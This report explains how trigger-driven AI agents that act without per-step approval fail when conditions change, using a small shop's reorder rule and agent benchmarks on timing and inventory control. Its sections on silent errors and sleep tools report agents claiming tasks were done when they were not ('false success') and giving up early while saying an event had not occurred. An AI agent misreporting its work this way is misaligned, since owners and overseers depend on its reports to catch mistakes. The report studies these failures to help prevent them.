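# Trigger-driven AI agents without per-step approval: how they fail when conditions change, and how the damage is limited

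## What trigger-driven agents are and what they assume

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email or placing an order, and ordinary software carries them out. Unlike a chat assistant, which waits for someone to type a message, a trigger-driven agent starts a run of several steps when a condition called the trigger is met. The trigger might be a stock level crossing a threshold, a clock reaching a set time or an event arriving from another system. The agents in this report don't need a person to approve each step before it takes effect.

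Trigger-driven agents have no settled name in the industry. Microsoft calls them "autonomous agents", while LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, calls them "ambient agents". *Introducing ambient agents* (Chase, 2025) defines these as agents that listen to a stream of events and act on it, sometimes on several events at once.

As of late 2026, trigger-driven agents do ordinary commercial work. The delivery company DoorDash lets software from Atomic, a Boston startup, place the daily purchase orders for hundreds of its DashMart locations, according to PYMNTS's *DoorDash Hands 90% of DashMart Purchasing to AI* (2026). The software automates 90% of the purchasing, and employees handle the exceptions it flags. For office work, Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, has a library of triggers that includes a new file, a completed task and a set interval (Microsoft,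 *Event trigger overview*). Individuals also run these agents. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) reports on a personal assistant with about 40 scheduled jobs that has run continuously since March 2026.

### From trigger to record

The example throughout is a small shop that stocks one product and orders 200 more units when 97 remain. When a sale reduces the stock from 98 to 97, the stock system sends out an event. In Copilot Studio, the agent receives such an event as a payload, a short message containing data about the event and any instructions the agent's author has added for handling it. The harness, which is the software that starts the language model and gives it tools and memory, passes the payload to the model along with the agent's standing instructions.

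The payload holds only a product code and the number 97, so the agent calls its tools to look up open orders, the supplier's price and the next delivery date. How much it should look up is a design choice. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a phone agent that can turn a flight-cancellation notice into a plan for rescuing the trip. Its harness treats each notification as one observation, never as the complete state of the world, and gathers further information only when needed. The difficulty is deciding when more is needed, because a run that stops looking too early acts on incomplete information.

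The model then chooses whether to place the order, wait, or write to the owner. Microsoft notes that an agent can select only actions its author has defined. The harness sends the order to the supplier under the shop's credentials and records the order number, the time, and the 200 units on order. The owner may never read this record, but the next run depends on it. On Wednesday the shelf holds fewer than 97 units, and only the entry "200 on order" keeps the next sale from starting a second purchase.

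A fixed script could do the same job in one line: at 97 or fewer, order 200. The script and the agent are woken in the same mechanical way. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) excludes a timer a user has set in advance from its definition of proactive behaviour, because the rule fully determines when it goes off. The language model makes a difference only after the agent wakes. It can read a supplier's email about a holiday closure and order early, which the script has no rule for, but it can also misread the email. Many commercial products combine fixed steps with a language model. The agents in *Ambient Agents*, documentation from the workplace automation vendor Moveworks, run a process that developers have laid out beforehand, with branches, data checks and sometimes a request for approval.

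A trigger-driven agent differs from a chat assistant more in oversight than in ability. A person who asks a chatbot a question knows what they wanted and reads the reply, so they check each answer in the normal course of using it. When the shop's agent finishes its run on Tuesday, nobody is waiting to check the result.

### Where the number 97 comes from

The shop sells 20 units a day on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so on roughly two days in three it sells between 15 and 25. The lead time, from placing an order to receiving it, is 4 days. During those days the shop lives off its shelf. It therefore has to order while it still holds four days' average sales, plus a reserve for busy days. The textbook chapter *Inventory Management* gives the rule as

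R = d × L + z × σ_L

R is the reorder point, d is the average daily demand, L is the lead time in days, and σ_L is the standard deviation of demand over the whole lead time. z is the number of standard deviations of protection the shop wants, and z × σ_L is the safety stock.

Busy and slow days partly cancel, so four days of sales vary by less than four times as much as one day. If the days are independent, their variances add up to 4 × 25 = 100, which gives a standard deviation of 10, or 5 × √4. The shop uses 1.65 for z. NC State's tutorial *Safety Stock Analysis* pairs that value with a 95% cycle service level, meaning a 95% chance that the stock lasts until the delivery comes. The sum is 80 + 1.65 × 5 × √4 = 96.5, or about 97.

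The 95% applies to each order, not to the year. At 200 units an order, the shop reorders about every ten days, or about 36 times a year, so it should expect to run out about twice a year even when everything works as designed. One empty shelf therefore doesn't prove there is a fault, which makes real faults harder to spot. According to the textbook chapter, the method covers only the probability of running out, not how many units short the shop would be.

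The agent receives only the number 97, not the reasoning behind it. Its operating assumptions are the facts that made 97 correct, and there are more of them than there are variables in the formula.

| Assumption | What must hold for the shop | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Sales average 20 a day with a standard deviation of 5, and one day's sales do not predict the next's | A heatwave lifts sales for a whole week |
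| Supply | Every delivery takes 4 days and arrives complete | The supplier moves to weekly deliveries |
| Data | "Stock" counts single units and includes those on order | The supplier's catalogue switches from units to cases of 12 |
| Permission | The agent's login works, and the owner still wants it to buy | The account behind the login closes |
| Timing | Sales reach the stock system at once, and the supplier takes orders every day | A public holiday shuts the warehouse |
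| Other actors | Nobody else buys the same stock or reacts to the agent's orders | A second program starts reordering too |

Some of these assumptions are implicit in the formula. It treats L as a constant, so the reorder point of 97 includes no reserve for a late truck. The square root assumes that each day's demand is independent of the others. In the extreme case where one busy day means four busy days, σ_L is 20 instead of 10, the safety stock doubles to 33, and the reorder point should be 113.

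### How conditions change

Demand and supply usually change without changing the format of the data. Sales figures still arrive in the same columns, only larger, and the agent keeps applying a rule that no longer fits. The section after next shows what this costs the shop.

A data field can change its meaning while keeping its name, and a file can be somewhere other than where a component looks for it. In the system Wu studied, one component searched three places for a registry file, but the deployment process had put the file in a fourth. The component fell back to an unfiltered mode and stayed there for five days. Its tests passed the whole time because the programmers had laid out the test files according to the same wrong assumption. I think the general danger with operating assumptions is that the people who write the checks tend to make the same assumptions.

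An agent can lose a permission it needs. According to Microsoft's overview, triggers run on the credentials of the agent's maker, so a shop's agent that depends on a former employee's account may stop ordering on the day someone closes that account. (A Microsoft notice that itelio reposted announced a preview, from July 30, 2026, of triggers that run on an end user's credentials instead.) An agent can also keep a permission it should have lost. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry stored information from one run to the next, points to cached credentials that grant access long after the user meant them to lapse.

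Cancelling a scheduled event removes the reason for work already under way. *ProEvent* (Li, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested eight language models and agent pipelines on keeping a user's timetable up to date from chat messages. The agents often acted when they should have done nothing, and they struggled with cancelled events. The chats were synthetic, so the results don't show how often these weaknesses would cause problems in a real office.

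Other actors differ from the rest of the list because the agent's own actions can change how they behave. If the supplier's software treats a run of large orders as rising demand and lengthens its delivery times, the shop's own purchases have increased its lead time.

### Errors that announce themselves and errors that do not

Some of these changes produce an obvious failure. For example, when a password has expired, the supplier's server refuses it, the harness logs the refusal, and the run stops. Someone still has to fix the problem, but they can learn about it from the log. A silent error is a wrong or missing action that produces no error message, so the system reports success or reports nothing.

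Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, tested one source of silent errors. They sent plausible but faulty requests, such as a filter with a slightly wrong name or a mistyped date, to 15 public research APIs (interfaces through which one program queries another). Eleven of the 15 returned a success code and a wrong result for at least one such request. Ten of them ignored a misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count, which in the worst case was 691 times too large. These are scientific databases and the researchers made the mistakes on purpose, so the figures do not give a rate for daily business, but they show that a success code is weak evidence of a right answer. If the shop's agent asked its supplier for open orders of one product but misnamed the filter, it might receive the open orders for everything,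 conclude that plenty was on the way and buy nothing.

The model itself can also introduce errors. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines "false success", where an agent reports that it finished a task but the state of the system shows otherwise. On AppWorld, a set of test tasks in personal apps whose outcomes are checked against a database, false success made up 75.8% of failures among agent designs that give an explicit completion signal. Rates for individual models ranged from 13% to 89%. Checking the order book is therefore more reliable than trusting an agent's report that it placed an order.

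The 22 silent failures Wu documented went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and about 70% were discovered because a person looked at the system's output. That share is high partly because Wu counted only failures that had a phase in which every automated indicator showed no problem. The evidence also comes from one system with one operator.

### What disappears with per-step approval

A person can read an agent's work before an action takes effect, while the run is going on, or once it is over.

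Under per-step approval, the agent waits for a person's approval before it acts. Chase calls this pattern "review". The agent drafts an action, and the person approves the draft, edits it or sends it back with comments. He argues that a company can release a fallible agent if a person checks its work before it takes effect, whereas an agent that runs entirely alone in the background "really can't make a mistake". Review also causes delay. If an order waits one day for the owner's signature, the shop has 97 units left to cover five days of sales, which average 100 units in total, so the delay uses up more than the whole safety stock.

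Supervision with the power to interrupt lets the agent send the order while a person or monitoring program watches. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes automated monitors that track an agent's behaviour in real time, flag anomalies, and either halt the agent or bring in a person. It ties the need for such monitoring to an action's stakes and reversibility, and to how freely the agent can choose tools and keep memories. Its tables class financial transactions as irreversible, which fits the shop's order, and scheduling as low-stakes, which is hard to accept for a hospital ward or an airline crew. The interruption must also come in time. If the supplier packs orders at five o'clock, the owner has until then to stop the order.

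With review afterwards, the agent acts without interruption and a person checks the record later. Copilot Studio's Activity page keeps a step-by-step list of triggers and reactions, and the shop's owner might read such a list every Friday. By then the agent has already sent the order, but the owner can still cancel or return it and correct the rule before the next one.

Companies mix these arrangements. Walmart (2025) said it was still evaluating which actions its agents should carry out alone and which still needed human approval. At DashMart, people see only the exceptions that the software flags. A silent error raises no flag, so it goes through with the 90% that they don't see.

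Asking an owner to approve each step also gives them a chance to notice when an action no longer makes sense. Dropping per-step approval removes this unplanned check, and no log records the loss. Suppose an agent always orders 200 units of a product, and the supplier's catalogue switches from units to cases of 12. The agent still orders 200. The message is well formed, the supplier accepts it and every log shows success. An owner who had to confirm the order would see 200 cases, or 2,400 units, and would know that the storeroom cannot hold them.

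Approval doesn't guarantee that mistakes are caught. The owner sees only what the agent puts on the screen, and may tap "confirm" out of habit (a later section covers how well people review such requests). Approval also doesn't help when the agent fails to propose an action it should have taken. The agent that misread the open orders as showing plenty of stock on the way sends the owner no request, so the mistake is caught only if someone knows that an order was due.

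## How an agent decides when to wake, and how it misses the moment

An agent starts a run when its trigger fires. The trigger is often a small piece of ordinary software that runs before the language model does. It can miss the condition it exists to detect, fire when the condition does not hold, fire late, fire twice, or stop working altogether. An agent that never starts a run leaves no draft, order or log entry.

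### Clocks, checks and events

With a fixed schedule, the shop could start its agent at six every evening, whatever the stock level. If the computer is off at six, some schedulers skip the run and don't make it up later. Clock changes can also cause a job to run twice or not at all, depending on the scheduler. In Berlin, for example, 2:30 in the morning doesn't occur on the night the clocks go forward and occurs twice on the night they go back.

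Polling means repeating a check at intervals and starting the agent only when the condition holds. It usually fails by acting late. If the shop checks its stock once a day, after closing, and the first sale of the morning takes the count past 97, the order goes out nearly a full day late, much as if it had waited for the owner's signature. To keep its 95% protection, the shop has to plan for five days of sales instead of four, which raises the reorder point to 20 × 5 + 1.65 × 5 × √5, or about 118. Hourly checks would cut the delay to an hour at most, or about two units of sales in a ten-hour day. The shop can afford them because looking up a stock count costs almost nothing, but having a language model read a web page every hour costs a good deal more.

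Incoming events remove the wait between checks, because the stock system sends the agent a message as soon as something changes. The agent then depends on each message arriving exactly once. If the agent's server is down when the count reaches 97, and the stock system doesn't resend the message, the agent misses the trigger. If the agent receives the message but its acknowledgement gets lost, the stock system may resend the message, and the agent starts a second run. Normally the second run would find "200 on order" and stop. But if the runs start within a second of each other, both can check the open orders before either has placed one, and the shop buys 400 units.

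A threshold turns a number into a yes-or-no condition. A rule that fires at exactly 97 fails when a customer buys three units at once and the count drops from 98 to 95. Changing the rule to "97 or fewer" fixes that. The designer must still decide whether the trigger fires once, when the count first reaches 97 or fewer, or at every sale while the count stays in that range. If it fires once and the message is lost, later sales won't send another, because the count has already crossed the threshold. If it fires at every sale, the agent gets about 20 more chances a day to place a missed order, but it could also repeat an order by mistake each time.

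### Why one threshold is not enough

A trigger that fires only when the count crosses a threshold can still fire repeatedly. Suppose it uses the shelf count alone and ignores units on order. A sale takes the count from 98 to 97, and the agent orders 200 units. A customer returns one, which brings the count back to 98, and the next sale takes it to 97 again, so the agent orders another 200. If the count keeps moving between 98 and 97, the agent can keep ordering even though the shop's needs have hardly changed.

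Engineers prevent this with two thresholds, an arrangement they call hysteresis. A thermostat set to 20 degrees might start the heating at 19 and stop it at 21, so that it doesn't switch on and off every few seconds around 20. Similarly, the shop's trigger could fire at 97 and then stay off until the shelf count reaches 150. A few returns can't lift the count that far, but the delivery of 200 units can, even if the shelf is empty when it arrives.

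The gap between the thresholds must be wider than the count's ordinary fluctuations, but narrow enough that every delivery raises the count past the upper threshold. If the supplier sends only 100 of the 200 units, and the shelf holds the average 17 when they arrive, the count rises to 117, which is too low to turn the trigger back on. When sales take the count back down past 97, the agent misses the reorder because the rule that prevented a duplicate order has kept the trigger off.

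Counting units on order as stock, as the shop's rule does, has much the same effect as a second threshold. The 200 units on order immediately raise the figure from 97 to 297, so a single return makes no difference. If the supplier cancels half the order, the figure drops by 100 and the trigger can fire again. This relies on a person or program recording the cancellation.

### When silence looks normal

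A trigger can stop working without anyone noticing. Someone pauses a scheduled job during an update and forgets to restart it, or the subscription that delivers events expires. The shop orders only about every ten days, so if the trigger fails the day after an order, nothing looks wrong until the next order is due. The stock then lasts about five more days. If the owner notices the problem only when the shelf is empty, the replacement stock takes another four days to arrive, and the shop loses about 80 sales.

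One remedy is a heartbeat, a regular signal that the trigger is still running (see the section on detecting silent errors). A trigger can also keep firing after the authority behind it has lapsed. This fault belongs in the same category as out-of-date memory and instructions.

### Phantom stock

A working trigger may never fire if the stock record it relies on is wrong. Suppose theft, breakage and miscounted deliveries have left the record 110 units too high. When customers have bought everything on the shelf, the record still shows 110. Because there is nothing left to sell, the record never falls to 97, and the agent never starts. These 110 units, which exist only in the record, are called phantom stock.

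A more capable language model would not help, because nothing wakes it. Adding a daily run would not help much either. Every evening the agent would look up the stock, find 110, compare it with 97 and conclude, correctly given its data, that no order is due.

Smaller errors do damage well before ordering stops. If the record shows 50 more units than the shelf holds, the shelf is down to 47 when the record reaches 97. Those 47 units have to cover four days in which the shop would normally sell 80, so the shelf stands empty for more than a day and a half in each order cycle. Orders still go out and deliveries still arrive, so the owner could easily blame the shortages on busy weeks. Once the gap reaches 98 units, the shelf empties while the record is still above 97, and ordering stops until someone corrects the record. A shop that loses one unit a week, less than 1% of its sales, reaches that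 point in under two years if nobody counts the shelf.

In *Information Inaccuracy in Inventory Systems*, Kang and Gershwin (2004) used equations and simulations to show that even a small rate of undetected loss can disrupt reordering and cause severe shortages, and that the revenue lost to empty shelves can far outweigh the lost stock. The shop, for example, lost 110 units to theft, breakage and miscounting. With the shelf empty, it misses 20 sales a day, so its missed sales equal that loss after five and a half days and keep growing.

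Inaccurate records are common, at least in the older evidence. Gel (2010) cites a 2001 study of two leading retailers in which almost 65% of the item records were wrong, with an average error of 35% of the target stock level. A wrong record can be too low rather than too high, in which case the agent wakes and buys goods the shop already has.

The shop can detect phantom stock from its sales. A day with no sales is four standard deviations below the average, which on a normal curve happens about once in 30,000 days. An extra trigger that fires after one trading day without a sale would catch the empty shelf and almost never raise a false alarm. This works because the product sells quickly. A spare part that sells once a month will normally go a week without a sale, so someone has to count the stock.

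### Letting the agent choose when to look

In the examples so far, a person set the schedule or the threshold. Some harnesses let the agent decide when to wake. They may give it a sleep tool, which suspends the run for as long as the model chooses. They may also let it write a watcher, a small program that repeatedly checks for a condition and resumes the run when it is met.

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents wait for an event. It has 100 tasks, such as telling the user when a share price reaches $500, set in imitations of ten web applications, including email, a calendar and a share-trading site. Each simulation lasts ten minutes. In 80 tasks the event occurs at a random moment. In the other 20 it never occurs, and the agent passes only if it is still watching at the end.

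The models were GPT-5.4 on a low reasoning setting, GPT-4o, and Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model that runs on local hardware. Each used either a sleep tool or a waiting tool. The waiting tool took a condition in plain words, such as "a new email to arrive". It compared the page with its earlier state once a second and passed any changes to the model, which checked whether they met the condition. The agents completed between 46% and 75% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 did best, and the team ran it again on tasks stretched to 40 minutes.

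| GPT-5.4 | Sleep tool | Waiting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute tasks completed | 68 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Median cost per task | $1.17 | $0.23 |
| Median reaction time | 42 seconds | 52 seconds |
| 40-minute tasks completed | 56 of 100 | 69 of 100 |
| Median cost per task | $4.65 | $0.48 |
| Median reaction time | 39 seconds | 55 seconds |

Agents with the sleep tool typically paused for only five or ten seconds between checks, if at all. Each check required another call to the model, so the cost rose with the length of the wait. The frequent checks let GPT-5.4 react a few seconds sooner. Most of its failures with the sleep tool in the 40-minute tasks came from giving up too early. In some of the shorter runs, it stopped watching and reported that the event had not happened, as if the user had asked it to check only once.

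However, the waiting tool was slightly more likely to miss an event altogether. On tasks where the agent had to keep acting, such as opening each chat to look for an attachment, GPT-5.4 completed 50% with the waiting tool and 60% with the sleep tool. The waiting tool compares versions of one page, so it can miss an attachment on another.

An agent that never reported anything would pass all 20 tasks without an event. GPT-4o with the sleep tool passed all 20 but completed only 14% of the tasks that required action. Most of the awaited events in the other tasks left a lasting trace, such as an email that stays in the inbox. Short-lived events, such as a supplier's one-hour discount, would be harder to catch.

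### Weeks instead of minutes

*ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) replayed between two weeks and two months of real news, market prices, company filings and Reddit posts on a simulated clock. Its eight tasks included writing a daily digest of popular posts, reporting prices every hour and entering company filings into a web form before the next market opening. It compared three ways of waking the agent: the sleep tool, watchers written by the agent, and cron, a fixed schedule to which the agent could add its own wake-ups. The study used eight cheaper models because stronger ones would have exhausted the budget. They were GPT-5.6 luna and terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3.7-plus, MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-flash.

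Fixed schedules helped most with routine duties. On the filings task, GPT-5.6 terra entered 23% of filings correctly and on time with the sleep tool, 71% with a watcher and 83% with cron. Agents that chose how long to sleep sometimes skipped whole days. In one run of the daily digest task, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked normally for a week, slept for three weeks, and then tried to deliver the remaining digests on the final day.

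A watcher can work very well when the job is mechanical. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite got 99.8% of the hourly price reports right with a watcher program it had written, compared with 57% when it slept and 37% under cron. Watchers were also very cheap, with two weeks of hourly reports from GPT-5.6 luna costing about one cent, compared with nearly $7 under cron. But luna's watcher runs averaged only 74% correct, with a standard deviation of 37 points, while its cron runs averaged 99.4% and barely varied. A mistake in a watcher can recur every hour until someone rewrites the program.

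Waking more often can also make decisions worse. In one task, agents maintained probability forecasts for 60 real-world questions. Agents under cron woke most often and repeatedly pushed their forecasts towards a confident yes or no. Their forecasts ended up worse than those of agents that slept. The shop's agent could make a similar mistake if it reconsidered its order after every slow or busy hour.

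In a task about spotting popular posts early, agents with the sleep tool usually picked an interval at the start and kept to it, so bad timing tended to persist. A run in which Qwen3.7-plus woke every 12 hours scored 5.5 out of 100, while runs with six-hour intervals scored 38. Even a reliable schedule doesn't ensure that the agent acts after waking. In one Qwen run under cron, the agent woke on time at every trigger and did nothing.

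Among the five strongest models on each task, results varied more between repeated runs of the same model and trigger than between different models or triggers. Jin and colleagues had only three to six runs for each pairing of model and trigger, so they don't rank the pairings. For a shop owner, one good trial month is weak evidence that the next month will go well.

### Recognising that the moment has come

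A simple rule can check whether a stock count is above 97, but it takes judgement to decide whether a supplier's email mentioning staff shortages next week calls for an early order. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine programs that make this kind of judgement. It used records of desktop activity, such as file edits and website visits, annotated to show which events called for help.

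The main measure, AUC, is the probability that a program gives a higher score to a random event that called for action than to a random one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect program gives 1. The best of the nine programs, a small model built on the links between events, files and web pages, reached 0.738, which means it ranked about one pair of events in four the wrong way round. It took 11 milliseconds per event. The best language-model trigger, a fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, reached 0.668. The language-model triggers took between 40 and 3,927 milliseconds per event, and the slowest wrote out a whole suggestion before deciding whether to make one. None had more than 8 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't show how a leading model would do.

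Timing gets harder when the agent has to remember an instruction while it does other work. Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, simulated a week of 80 steps with 81 scored tasks, such as taking medicine at 21:00 or booking an appointment when a slot opens. Some cues appeared in the story. Others, such as the time or a new email, stayed hidden until the agent checked for them. The score was

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

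where TP is the number of due tasks the agent chose, FP the number of actions it chose that were not due, and FN the number of due tasks it missed. The models were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3, Mistral Small 3.2 and three sizes of Qwen3.

Without any aid, the agents averaged 60.0%. When they could switch on a periodic reminder to check the hidden sources, the average rose to 65.1%, and GPT-5.4 reached 79.1%. When the software forced a reminder every 30 simulated minutes, the average fell to 57.8%, and mistaken actions rose to 489, from 199 without reminders. Success rates were lowest, at most 16.7%, on tasks that depended on a hidden source other than the clock. A closure notice that the supplier posts only on its website is a cue of this kind.

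Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, later improved these scores by giving agents a list of pending intentions, each with its goal, any condition, and the evidence for it. The agent compares new events with the list and removes a one-time entry after acting on it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 0.52 to 0.76 on PM-Bench, and its false alarm rate fell by more than half, though it still missed about a quarter of its tasks. Memory tools that retrieve past text resembling the present situation were less reliable. In one example, two of them led the agent to call an insurance desk too early, and one prompted the call again after the user had cancelled it.

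Models that rarely miss the moment to act may also act after it has passed. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models bring up an earlier fact, unprompted, when it becomes relevant, for example that a cello is still in the trunk of the taxi. GPT-5.2 on a high reasoning setting did so in 98% of the basic cases, but when the conversation had already resolved the problem, it correctly stayed quiet only 44% of the time. The older GPT-4o brought up the fact in 63% of the basic cases and correctly stayed quiet in 83% of the resolved ones. In the shop, a model like GPT-5.2 would probably remember the supplier's holiday closure and order early, but it might do so even after the owner had bought the extra stock.

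To prevent such mistakes on PM-Bench, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, had software block every action that a model call judged not to be due. For the open model Qwen3.6-35B, the software refused about 22 choices per run, 17 of which were due. The score fell from 0.63 with no aid to 0.55, while showing the model a record of its tasks raised it to 0.72. Blocking worked far better in simulated procurement projects, where the software checked recorded facts, such as whether a step was already complete. There it raised the success rate of the larger Qwen3-235B from 38% to 98%. On this evidence, ordinary code should decide whether the shop's count has reached 97, and the model should get the supplier's email together with a record of what is already on order.

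## Ordering stock when demand or supply shifts

Even with a working trigger and an accurate stock record, the shop's agent can place the wrong order if demand or delivery times have changed since someone calculated the reorder point of 97.

### Three changes to the shop

Suppose a competitor closes and demand rises to 30 units a day. When the count reaches 97, the agent finds no open orders and buys 200 units, as instructed. Customers want 120 units during the four days before the delivery arrives, so the stock runs out after just over three days and the shop misses about 23 sales. The chance that the stock lasts until the delivery has dropped from 95% to about 1%. If the standard deviation of daily demand is still 5 units, the reorder point should now be 120 + 16.5, or about 137.

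The shortage recurs in every order cycle. When 200 units arrive on an empty shelf, they take 3.4 days to sell down to 97, and the next delivery comes 4 days after that. In those 7.4 days, customers want 223 units but the shop has only 200 to sell. The stock system doesn't record unmet demand, so it shows 27 units a day instead of 30. An agent that recalculated the reorder point from these sales would get 124, which is still too low. Its estimate would be better if it excluded the time when the shelf was empty.

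Suppose demand falls to 8 a day instead. The agent again orders 200 units when stock falls to 97. Only 32 units sell before the delivery, so the shelf holds 265 afterward, enough for 33 days. No customer complains, and the only signs of the problem are tied-up cash and a full storeroom. If the product keeps for two weeks, the shop can sell at most 112 of each 200 units before they spoil. Lowering the reorder point to the correct 49 would not prevent this waste, because the order size of 200 also assumed sales of 20 a day.

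Finally, suppose demand stays at 20 units a day but the supplier starts taking 7 days to deliver. Customers want 140 units in that time. The shelf is empty in under five days and stays empty for more than two. The reorder point should be 140 + 1.65 × 5 × √7, or about 162. Because daily demand has not changed, the agent would have to compare order dates with delivery dates to find the cause.

| | As designed | Demand 30 a day | Demand 8 a day | Lead time 7 days |
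|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock when the agent orders | 97 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Average demand before delivery | 80 | 120 | 32 | 140 |
| Result at delivery | 17 left | 23 sales missed | 65 left | 43 sales missed |
| Correct reorder point | 97 | 137 | 49 | 162 |

In every column, the log shows a count of 97, no open orders and a purchase of 200. Someone who checked the log against the agent's instructions would find nothing wrong.

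### Reacting too slowly and chasing noise

The agent can adjust by recalculating the reorder point as new sales come in, but it has to decide how much weight to give them. If it averages its whole sales history, it reacts too slowly. After 100 days at 20 units a day and 10 days at 30, the average is 20.9, so the reorder point has risen only from 97 to 100 when it should be 137.

Even when average demand is steady at 20 a day, the shop sells 30 or more on about eight days a year by chance. An agent that responded to single days would raise the reorder point to 137 each time and buy extra stock for a rise that had not happened. Averaging the last five days is a compromise. The reorder point catches up with a real jump within a week, but chance alone still moves it by about 9 units in either direction. A later section covers statistical tests for telling a real shift from chance variation.

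The delay between ordering and receiving makes both mistakes harder to correct. *Non-Stationary Inventory Control with Lead Times* (2026) points out that customers buy at the new rate from stock that was ordered under past demand. An agent that noticed a jump to 30 on the first day would still wait four days for extra units.

### Testing a formula against language models

A language model might detect a shift before it shows in an average, or predict one from the calendar. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with InventoryBench, a set of 1,320 simulated ordering problems. Each problem covers one product for about 50 periods and starts with no stock and five past demand figures. In 720 problems, the demand is synthetic and follows one of ten patterns. The other 600 use weekly sales of 200 H&M clothing products in 2019 and give the model product descriptions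 and dates.

Deliveries arrive immediately, after four periods, or unpredictably. In the unpredictable setting, an order is equally likely to take one, two or three periods or never arrive. The profit on a sale is 1, 4 or 19 times the cost of holding a unit for one period.

The formula resembles the shop's, but it orders up to a target instead of buying a fixed 200 units:

Target = (1 + L) × m + z × s × √(1 + L)

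L is the promised lead time in periods, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of all demand so far. The formula includes an extra period because the system orders only once per period, just as the shop planned for five days instead of four because it checked daily. The system orders the target minus all stock on hand or on order, but no single order can exceed m + 1.65 × s.

Baek and colleagues compared four methods of ordering stock. The first used only the formula, and the second used only the model. In the third, the formula recommended an order and the model made the final choice. In the fourth, the model estimated the lead time and future demand, and the formula computed the order from those estimates. The model received a fresh prompt each period, along with any notes it had saved.

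The score is the profit after holding costs, divided by the profit from selling every unit demanded with nothing left over. Losses count as zero.

| Method | Gemini 3 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.445 | 0.445 | 0.445 |
| Model alone | 0.494 | 0.459 | 0.460 |
| Formula recommends, model decides | 0.538 | 0.514 | 0.461 |
| Model forecasts, formula orders | 0.501 | 0.493 | 0.458 |

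With Gemini and Grok, both combinations scored higher than the formula or the model alone, although Gemini scored only slightly higher when it supplied forecasts than when it worked alone. GPT-5 Mini scored almost the same in all three roles, and Baek and colleagues suggest it tended to ignore the formula's advice.

The best method depended heavily on the deliveries. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SabreAgent*, recomputed the scores for each setting from the released results. Combining their figures for synthetic and real demand gives the following for Gemini 3 Flash:

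| Method | Immediate delivery | Four periods | Unpredictable, with lost orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.751 | 0.429 | 0.154 |
| Model alone | 0.785 | 0.346 | 0.353 |
| Formula recommends, model decides | 0.796 | 0.434 | 0.385 |
| Model forecasts, formula orders | 0.820 | 0.442 | 0.241 |

(Baek and colleagues' text gives 0.218 for the last figure, which does not fit their overall score of 0.501.)

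When deliveries were predictable, it worked best to have the model forecast demand and the formula calculate orders. A four-period delay reduced the model's performance most when it worked alone, because it then had to track several orders in transit. When orders could disappear, the methods that gave the model the final decision performed far better than the others.

### Why the formula does better when demand is stable

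The results by demand pattern, again for Gemini 3 Flash, leave out the problems with lost orders.

| Demand pattern | Formula alone | Model alone | Formula recommends, model decides | Model forecasts, formula orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.802 | 0.653 | 0.771 | 0.780 |
| Sudden rise | 0.774 | 0.703 | 0.789 | 0.800 |
| Sudden fall | 0.557 | 0.567 | 0.611 | 0.656 |
| Rising trend | 0.626 | 0.749 | 0.761 | 0.791 |
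| Falling trend | 0.521 | 0.597 | 0.600 | 0.657 |
| Change in variability | 0.706 | 0.583 | 0.666 | 0.660 |
| Regular cycle | 0.676 | 0.585 | 0.644 | 0.661 |
| Several shifts | 0.700 | 0.628 | 0.699 | 0.699 |
| Temporary spike or dip | 0.651 | 0.595 | 0.644 | 0.668 |
| Each period linked to the last | 0.756 | 0.637 | 0.708 | 0.717 |
| All synthetic | 0.677 | 0.630 | 0.689 | 0.709 |
| H&M products | 0.486 | 0.488 | 0.525 | 0.537 |

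When demand is stable, the formula's assumptions are true. Every past figure comes from the same distribution, so averaging all of them gives the best estimate, and any further pattern a model finds isn't real. In one problem, demand averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 25, which makes a figure of 145 as unusual as a day of 29 sales in the shop. After periods of 122, 121 and 145, Gemini inferred that the average had moved to about 130 or more and forecast 145 to 150 for the next period. Demand was then 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63. Gemini had recorded the supposed shift in its notes, and it spent many later periods revising its explanation.

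The same tendency to look for changes helps when demand really shifts. In another problem, average demand doubled from 100 to 200 in period 16, and the first figure after the jump was 273. Gemini treated this as something that could be an outlier or a new level, waited for one more figure, 170, and then planned for about 220. The formula gives old and new figures equal weight, so its average would have been about 111 at that point and still only about 163 at the last order, 34 periods after the jump.

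The formula lost more when demand suddenly fell than when it suddenly rose. A shop that has ordered too little can order more next time, but it has to wait for customers to buy any surplus. With a four-period delay and a profit of 4 times the holding cost, the formula scored 0.286 after a sudden fall, and Gemini's forecasts raised the score to 0.539.

For the H&M products, the model also used general knowledge to predict that swimwear sales would grow in March and slow by November, before the sales figures alone could have shown either change. Baek and colleagues' formula had no access to the dates or product descriptions, but a retailer could add seasonal adjustments to a formula without using a language model for every order.

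### Why the model copes better with lost orders

The formula subtracts everything on order from its target, so if a shipment disappears but the record still lists it, the formula keeps subtracting it. A lost order of 200 units would stop the shop's purchases in the same way as phantom stock.

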